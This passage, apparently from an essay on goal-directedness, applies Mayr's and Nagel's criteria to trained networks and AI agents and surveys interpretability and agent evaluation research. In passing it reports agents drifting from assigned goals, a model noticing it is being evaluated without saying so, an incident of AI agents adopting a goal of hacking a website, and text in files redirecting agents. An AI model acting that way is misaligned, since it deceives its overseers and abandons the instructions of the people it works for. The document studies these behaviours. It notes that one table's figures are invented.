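The same work suggests a better form of the objection. *WeightCode* notes that separately trained networks may carry out related functions in different coordinates, so an edit calculated for one may not work in another, and the procedure has to measure each network afresh. By contrast, nearly all organisms share one code for turning DNA into protein, which is why bacteria can make human insulin from a human gene. Weights have no such shared code, so they are not coded information if "coded" means written in a common code. But Mayr's definition says "coded or prearranged", and weights could still count as prearranged, just as a clock's notched wheel can even if it doesn't fit another clock.

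The last objection is that a trained network is an artifact, and Mayr eventually treated artifacts as only analogs of teleonomic systems. On his later accounts, weights and the code that runs them resemble a program but come from the wrong source, so he would not have counted them as one in 1992. The objection does not concern how weights work, and on his 1974 account the weights and code are a program.

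The favorable verdict also means less than it seems to. If someone picks the controller's weights at random and gets *w* = 0.3 and *b* = 2, the controller will reliably take an insulated room to 6.7 °C. Mayr allowed that a program might come from a single lucky mutation, so if origin is irrelevant, he would have to count these random weights as a program too. A large network with random weights, however, would seldom lead to the same outcome across different inputs. Having weights is therefore no sign of having a goal, and one has to find out what a given set of weights leads to.

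### Objections from the genome dispute

Several objections to calling the genome a program are weaker when applied to trained weights. Godfrey-Smith's complaint about vague analogies with computers hardly applies, since a computer runs the weights. Ordinary use also leaves the weights unchanged, whereas methylation changes DNA in response to its surroundings. But the weights do nothing without an input, so Mayr would again have to drop his claim that the program initiates the process.

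Singling out the weights is also easier to justify than singling out DNA from the rest of the egg, because engineers can exchange the parts of their system more cleanly than embryologists can exchange the parts of an egg. An engineer can load different weights into the same code on the same chips and get different behavior, or run the same weights on another make of chip and get nearly the same behavior. A few hundred lines of code can be enough to run a model with billions of weights.

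The missing blueprint is as much of a problem as before, and so is the danger of inferring a program from an outcome and then using it to explain that outcome. With a network, however, researchers can record every activation, change one of them, and run the same situation again. This can give them evidence about the program other than the behavior it is supposed to explain.

### Evolved animats

An experiment described in *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) shows how a goal can be obvious to an observer but hard to find in the system. Simulated creatures, called animats, live at the bottom of a small digital world where blocks fall one at a time. An animat scores by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Its brain is a network of simple logic elements, with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. Digital genes specify the connections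 and what each element does.

The researchers started with 50 populations of animats that had no connections and evolved them by mutation and selection for 60,000 generations. Thirteen populations produced animats that caught or avoided every block correctly. The natural description of such an animat, that it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, predicts its behavior perfectly, but Albantakis points out that this is just the rule the experimenters used for selection.

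Some of the successful brains had only two hidden elements, which together with the motors could hold at most four yes-or-no distinctions. In a similar task, animats with ten hidden elements carried only about 0.6 bits of information about the blocks beyond what their sensors registered at that moment. Such brains had little room for a blueprint. As with the thrush and winter, the selection rule explains why the animat's program evolved, but the program may contain only responses that happen to satisfy the rule.

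The animats are also a difficult case for Mayr's 2004 requirement of an "evolved program". They seem to meet it, because selection among random variants produced them, but they are artifacts running on a university's computer.

Six of the 13 successful populations evolved brains with feedback between elements, while the brains of the rest passed signals in one direction only. Albantakis argues that a system must form a unit distinct from its surroundings to have goals of its own. According to integrated information theory, which measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another, only the brains with feedback form such a unit. Mayr did not require this, and he would have had no reason to separate the two kinds of brain, since both do the task equally well under the control of inherited information.

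Information an observer can extract from a brain may play no part in what the brain does, which is a more useful warning for Mayr's purposes. Later studies tested whether the information plays a part by changing it and watching what happened.

### The maze and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

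The choice was partly predictable from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the network had to choose. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two places diverged, these distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels whose activations formed a rough map of where the cheese was. They replaced these activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese had been in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it had been in the same place. They could also send the network toward a chosen spot by raising just one of 32,768 activations. This worked only partly, and less well than moving the cheese itself, so the network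 must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

Editing the activations changed where the network located the cheese, but not whatever in the weights makes it approach cheese. The edited activations therefore represent the cheese's location, which is narrower than a stored goal. Putting a decoy goose in front of a gosling would do much the same as the edit. In Mayr's terms, the weights hold an open program with a place for the cheese's location, which perception fills in for each maze. The tendency to go to the corner looks more like a closed program, since training fixed the destination, but Mini and colleagues traced only the circuits for cheese.

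### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network trained to play Sokoban planned ahead, even though its designers had given it no explicit model of how the game works. The network had learned the game over 250 million moves, on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes.

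The researchers trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict from the activations for each square whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before starting, the routes improved during the wait.

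To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations to favor the long one. When the route was for the player, the network took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer altered. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in about 30%. When the route was for a box, the targeted alterations succeeded in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

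These plans are the best example of Mayr's blueprint in a trained network. A plan is material, it forms before the pushes it guides, and changing it changes where the box goes. But the network makes each plan as it is needed, for one level, so the plan is a temporary program produced by a longer-lasting one. The turkey's genes similarly produce the program in its nervous system, though that program lasts for years.

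The instructions are in the weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read some of these instructions directly from the weights of a network of the same design. They found small grids of weights that lengthen a planned route by one square in a given direction, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Other weights produce negative values at walls, which stop a route and erase its last few squares so that another can replace it. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so planned routes turn mainly when they can't continue straight.

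Taufeeque and colleagues tested this reading in two ways. Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that carried plans cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those in the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. When they multiplied the route-lengthening weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. Routes start at boxes and targets and grow toward each other, so someone who knew what these weights did could work out the goal without finding any part that represented a finished puzzle. Even in this small network, the researchers could not say what 21 of the 96 channels were for.

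### Reading goals from language models in late 2026

Nobody has read a large language model's weights that thoroughly. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to focus on a complete account of how networks work, but has shifted toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

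One of Lindsey's reasons concerns how to discover a model's goals. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have relied on reading it. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it writes may reveal less about how it reached an answer.

Other researchers are more hopeful about interpreting the weights. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the new estimate as a working hypothesis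 and warns against relying on the exact percentages. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such results hold for models whose designs are secret.

Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not be a list of goals. One neuron in Cammarata's study responds to the *Titanic*, which is evidence of what the model can recognize but not of what it tends to bring about. Similarly, in the two-weight controller, *b* pushes the temperature up and *w* sets how strongly a warm room counters that push, but someone who knew both facts would still have to combine them to get 20 °C.

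Tools that read activations are more advanced. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved method for identifying the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. The method also helped automated investigators identify what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked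 their findings by other methods.

Even if these tools gave better descriptions, they could still miss a program in Mayr's sense. A thrush carries its migration program in June, when its behavior does not show where it will go in autumn. A goal in a model's weights may likewise leave no trace in the activations until some prompt brings it out, and an investigator who never tries that prompt will not see it.

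## Applying Nagel's criteria to AI agents

A tester can look for plasticity and persistence in an AI agent without reading its weights, because both show in its behavior. A coding agent, for example, combines a language model with an ordinary program called a scaffold. The model outputs requests for actions, such as opening a file or running a test. The scaffold carries out these actions and adds the results to the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input. The context begins with standing instructions, called the system prompt, and grows with every step. Nagel died before such agents existed, so applying his criteria to them requires reasoning from his definitions.

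### Where the agent ends

Okasha notes that we can usually restate the goal of an animal's behavior as the goal of the whole organism. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, that is also the swallow's goal. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of the whole organism. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests, and its first attempt fails two of them. Whether the system responds to those failures depends on what we include in the system.

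| What counts as the system | What happens after the tests fail | Is it persistent? |
|---|---|---|
| The model, giving a single answer | Nothing, because the model never learns of the failure | No |
| The model with its tools and scaffold | The model reads the test results and revises the code | Yes, until the agent gives up |
| The model, its tools and the user | If the agent gives up, the user sends it back to work | Yes, until the user gives up |

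As with the remote-controlled boat, the system should include whatever makes the corrections, which in an AI agent may be something other than the model. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common verification step that checks whether an agent has met its goal before the agent declares a task complete, and prompts more work if it has not. A model that tends to stop too early can therefore be part of a very persistent agent. A tester can find out how much the model contributes to this persistence by switching off the verification step and repeating the trials.

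It is harder to decide whether the user is part of the system, because the same person may set the task, point out mistakes and change the task halfway through. If the user is outside the system, a new request is a disturbance, and an agent that drops its old task has failed to persist, whereas the same request may be a correction if the user is inside. It is usually better to leave the user out of the system and keep the task fixed during each trial, because a user who keeps steering the agent back to the task could hide its lack of persistence.

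A coding agent can go on repairing a program while its user is asleep, which is a reason to doubt that the agent is only an instrument. When people use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable, Bedau says that the goal-directed system consists of the people using it. Unlike the agent, that marble does nothing to correct a bad measurement.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) answers a similar objection, that software can't have goals because the goal belongs only to the human operator. Its example is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face. Another AI agent, not a person, had supplied that goal. This doesn't refute the objection, because a person presumably started the agent that supplied the goal. A better answer, suggested by the thermostat in the empty office, is that a system can be directed toward a goal wherever the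 goal came from. The incident also raises a question about boundaries, because if other agents took over whenever one failed, the group would be persistent even if no single agent was.

### Turning the criteria into trials

A tester can test plasticity by starting the agent from different conditions and blocking its usual routes. For a coding agent, the tester could put the relevant function in an unexpected file or block the download of a package the agent needs. The starting conditions should require different actions, as with the rat in the maze.

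A test of persistence has to disturb the agent after it has begun, for example by having another program undo one of its edits. Text can also disturb a language model, a possibility Nagel had no reason to consider. An agent reads its instructions and its data in the same context, so a comment in a file or a sentence in an email may redirect it much as a new instruction would. Nagel's definition can cover this because it includes internal events that threaten the goal state, and the comment becomes part of the agent's internal state once the agent has read it.

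A system meets the orthogonality criterion if the link between a disturbance and its correction comes from the system's organization rather than from a law of nature. Software nearly always meets it. For example, a model rewrites a function after a failed test because the scaffold gives it the test result, and no law of nature connects the two events. If an engineer stopped the scaffold from passing on the result, any test result could occur alongside any edit.

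A simulated marble shows how little this criterion excludes. Suppose a program stores the marble's position in one variable and the restoring force in another, and calculates the force from the position. When the marble moves off center, the stored force changes in a way that helps bring it back. Deleting one line of code disconnects the variables, and then any force is compatible with any position. The simulated marble therefore passes a test that a real marble fails, although both move in the same way. If the stored force didn't count as part of the system because it is only a number, the same reasoning would count against a digital thermostat, which also works with stored numbers and which Nagel would have wanted to include.

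A script that never checks its own work fails the orthogonality test, because nothing in it changes when something goes wrong, but a persistence test would already have shown that. For software, then, the orthogonality test adds little to the persistence test. Disconnecting parts of an agent is still useful, because it shows whether the model or the scaffold makes the corrections.

### A coding agent and a script

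Suppose a programmer wants to change how an application reads dates. A coding agent and a fixed script can both do this in the original copy of the code. The script opens a particular file, replaces three lines, installs a package and stops. A tester then makes 20 disturbed versions of the task, five of each of four kinds, and counts how often the application ends up reading dates correctly. The tester also runs two other systems: the agent without access to test results or error messages, and a script that checks the dates at the end and starts again if they are wrong. All the numbers in the table are invented.

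| Disturbance | Agent | Agent without test results or error messages | Script | Script that checks and repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant file is in a different folder | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The usual source of the package is unavailable | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another program undoes an edit once | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A comment in the code asks for a different job | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Total out of 20 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

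The first two disturbances test plasticity. The agent succeeds in nine of these ten versions, and neither script succeeds in any. The undone edit tests persistence. With a single added check, the improved script replaces the lost edit every time, so on Nagel's account it is persistent against that disturbance, much as a thermostat is against cold weather. The agent differs from the improved script mainly in the variety of disturbances it can handle.

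The scripts seem to have an advantage in the five versions with the comment, but only because they can't read it. The comment doesn't test a script's persistence, just as repainting the walls of a maze doesn't test a rat's. Including disturbances that pose no real threat to the system being tested makes the total misleading. In the other 15 versions, the agent succeeds in 13, the improved script in 5 and the original script in none.

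Hiding the test results and error messages halves the agent's successes, which suggests that it was using them to correct its work. It never recovers from the undone edit because it no longer learns that anything is wrong. Its results with the comment stay the same, so something other than this feedback must help it resist distraction. But with only five versions of each kind, a difference of one or two successes could easily be due to chance.

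The trials also don't show whether the agent's goal is to make the application work or to pass the tests. To find out, the tester would need a version of the trials with a faulty test.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin brought any reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

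An agent that ignores the coin may still collect it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The original agents showed plasticity with respect to reaching the right-hand end, because each level required different jumps. An observer who had seen only the training levels could have said they showed plasticity with respect to reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end or just to move right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just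 before the wall. An agent as a whole may therefore pursue something other than what one of its parts rates highly.

Placing the coins randomly in even 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were placed.

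Langosco and colleagues distinguished pursuing the wrong goal from losing the ability to pursue one. In a simple grid, they compared a path to where the goal used to be with the path of a system that got stuck when its starting point changed. They calculated the probability that each path came from a system aiming at a particular square rather than one following an arbitrary rule, and got 0.9999 for the path to the old goal and about 0.07 for the other. The system that went to the old goal therefore passes a test of plasticity, though for the wrong goal, while the one that got stuck fails it for any goal. These experiments provide little evidence about persistence, because the researchers did not interfere with the agents once a level had begun.

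### How well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The measure compares the hypothesis that a system pursues a given goal with some level of competence against the hypothesis that it chooses at random.

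In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives that move a probability of 0.8. A prediction's accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which here is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

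Of Nagel's criteria, the measure by MacDermott and colleagues comes closest to plasticity. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes left scores zero, although it finds the cheese half the time. The measure also discourages testers from describing a goal too broadly. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the score for reaching it fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

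The measure has no requirement corresponding to orthogonality, so it doesn't exclude the marble in the bowl. Suppose someone places the marble to the left or right of the center and treats rolling left and rolling right as its two options. The marble always rolls toward the center and scores 0.69, well above the mouse's 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get the maximum score for cheese, because its behavior is equally predictable.

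Persistence affects the score only through disturbances in the environment, such as a wind in the grid world that sometimes blew the agent off course. MacDermott and colleagues warn that changing the conditions can change the score. The score also depends on the choice of variables. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation is perfectly directed toward its own actions, so there is little point in measuring how strongly a language model is directed toward the text it writes.

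### Lack of skill and lack of direction

An agent that fails a trial may lack the skill to reach the goal, or may have the skill and not use it. On Nagel's account, a goal-directed system needs to adjust to changes only within certain limits, so an agent's lack of skill can narrow those limits without showing that it has no goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities. Their score is:

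(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Suppose also that choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and that the model measures blocks well enough to build an 18 cm tower but builds one of 17 cm. It has made two thirds of the possible improvement over random choice, so its score is 0.67. A model that was worse at measuring could build a shorter tower and still score 1 if the tower was as tall as its measuring skill allowed.

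Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing them separately. They ran eight models 30 times on each task, and most performed worse than their abilities allowed. Every model took fewer measurements of the blocks when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

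Two of the tasks come close to testing persistence. In one, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each report from the environment had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but still scored very highly, so they were using nearly all the skill they had. In the other, a tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models that rebuilt more often tended to be more goal-directed on the main tasks.

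The formula treats any loss of performance on a larger task as a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues found that a longer context did not explain the loss, but combining several skills may itself be a skill, so the loss could reflect a lack of ability instead. They also did not vary the available routes to the goal in a way that would test plasticity. They ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

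Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for the difference inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids toward a goal square, one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This is good evidence of plasticity, because each change required different moves.

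The researchers then used the model's activations to reconstruct a map of where it located itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Those moves look like failures of skill, since the model seems to have headed for the goal but misjudged the layout.

That percentage should be read with some caution. Two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also matched the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which suggests that the reconstruction missed some of the information the model was using. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered the activations in every layer at once.

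Arghal and colleagues also tested whether a useless key would distract the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. After they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They did not push the model off course partway through a run, so they tested persistence less thoroughly than plasticity.

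### Pressure to change goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal when they read arguments for a different one. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt set its goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing emissions, and the stocks that suited one goal did not suit the other. The agent then read news articles and emails that favored the other goal but did not order the agent to adopt it. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its assigned goal without this pressure, and 60% under it, had a drift score of 0.2.

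The researchers ran four models 20 times each. When the system prompt stated only the profit goal, the models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell significantly when the prompt added that profit was the agent's only goal and that the agent should ignore emissions.

Resisting this pressure is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems because, as Arike and colleagues point out, an agent can keep to its goal by repeating what it did in earlier quarters, which requires no adjustment. In another version, the agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then switch to their main goal, so repeating earlier actions led to failure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with temporary phases of 64 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks they already owned than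 at avoiding new ones.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

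Taking over a run that has already gone wrong is closer to what Nagel meant by persistence, because the agent has to compensate for a departure from its goal. But this classification depends on whether we count the record of earlier steps as part of the agent. If we do, the researchers altered the agent's memory and tested its persistence. If we count it as part of the surroundings instead, they gave the agent an unusual starting point and tested its plasticity.

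Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule put speed before security by telling the agent to skip a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued for keeping the check. GPT-5 mini followed this rule in all ten runs at first, but was breaking it in all ten by the ninth task. It broke the rule far less often when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed.

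This difference suggests that training had given GPT-5 mini a tendency toward secure code that could override its prompt. Under Nagel's criteria, the model would then have two competing goals, with the trained one more persistent. Saebo and colleagues also found that some agents increasingly broke a rule even without opposing comments. A second model checked whether these violations looked intentional and did not confirm this for most of them, so they may have been failures of skill. The researchers counted broken rules rather than completed tasks, and an agent could abandon the rule while still persisting with the programming.

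### Goals that last as long as a prompt

Apart from the CoinRun agents, most of these agents received their goals in a prompt. Such a goal may last an afternoon and be absent from the agent's next conversation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that takes account of this. A system at level 0 only reacts. At level 1 it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and at level 2 it keeps a goal within a single context or over a short period.

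Nagel set no minimum duration for a goal. A torpedo may pursue a ship for only a few minutes, and turning a thermostat's dial changes its goal at once. A goal that lasts only as long as a model's prompt can therefore count if the tester runs the trials while the prompt is in place, though the goal belongs to the model and prompt together.

The model might still have the more general goal of doing whatever its prompt asks. One can test this by treating the prompt as a starting condition and varying it. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues argue that we can fully appreciate how goal-directed an instruction-taking agent is only if we include the instruction among the variables that define its goal.

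Menon and colleagues ran a trial of this kind. After an agent had spent 15 steps maximizing profits, they changed its system prompt, without telling it, so that its goal was to minimize emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although a version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually succeeded. The models that failed kept pursuing the old goal after its prompt had been replaced, presumably because their context still contained the record of the 15 steps spent pursuing it.
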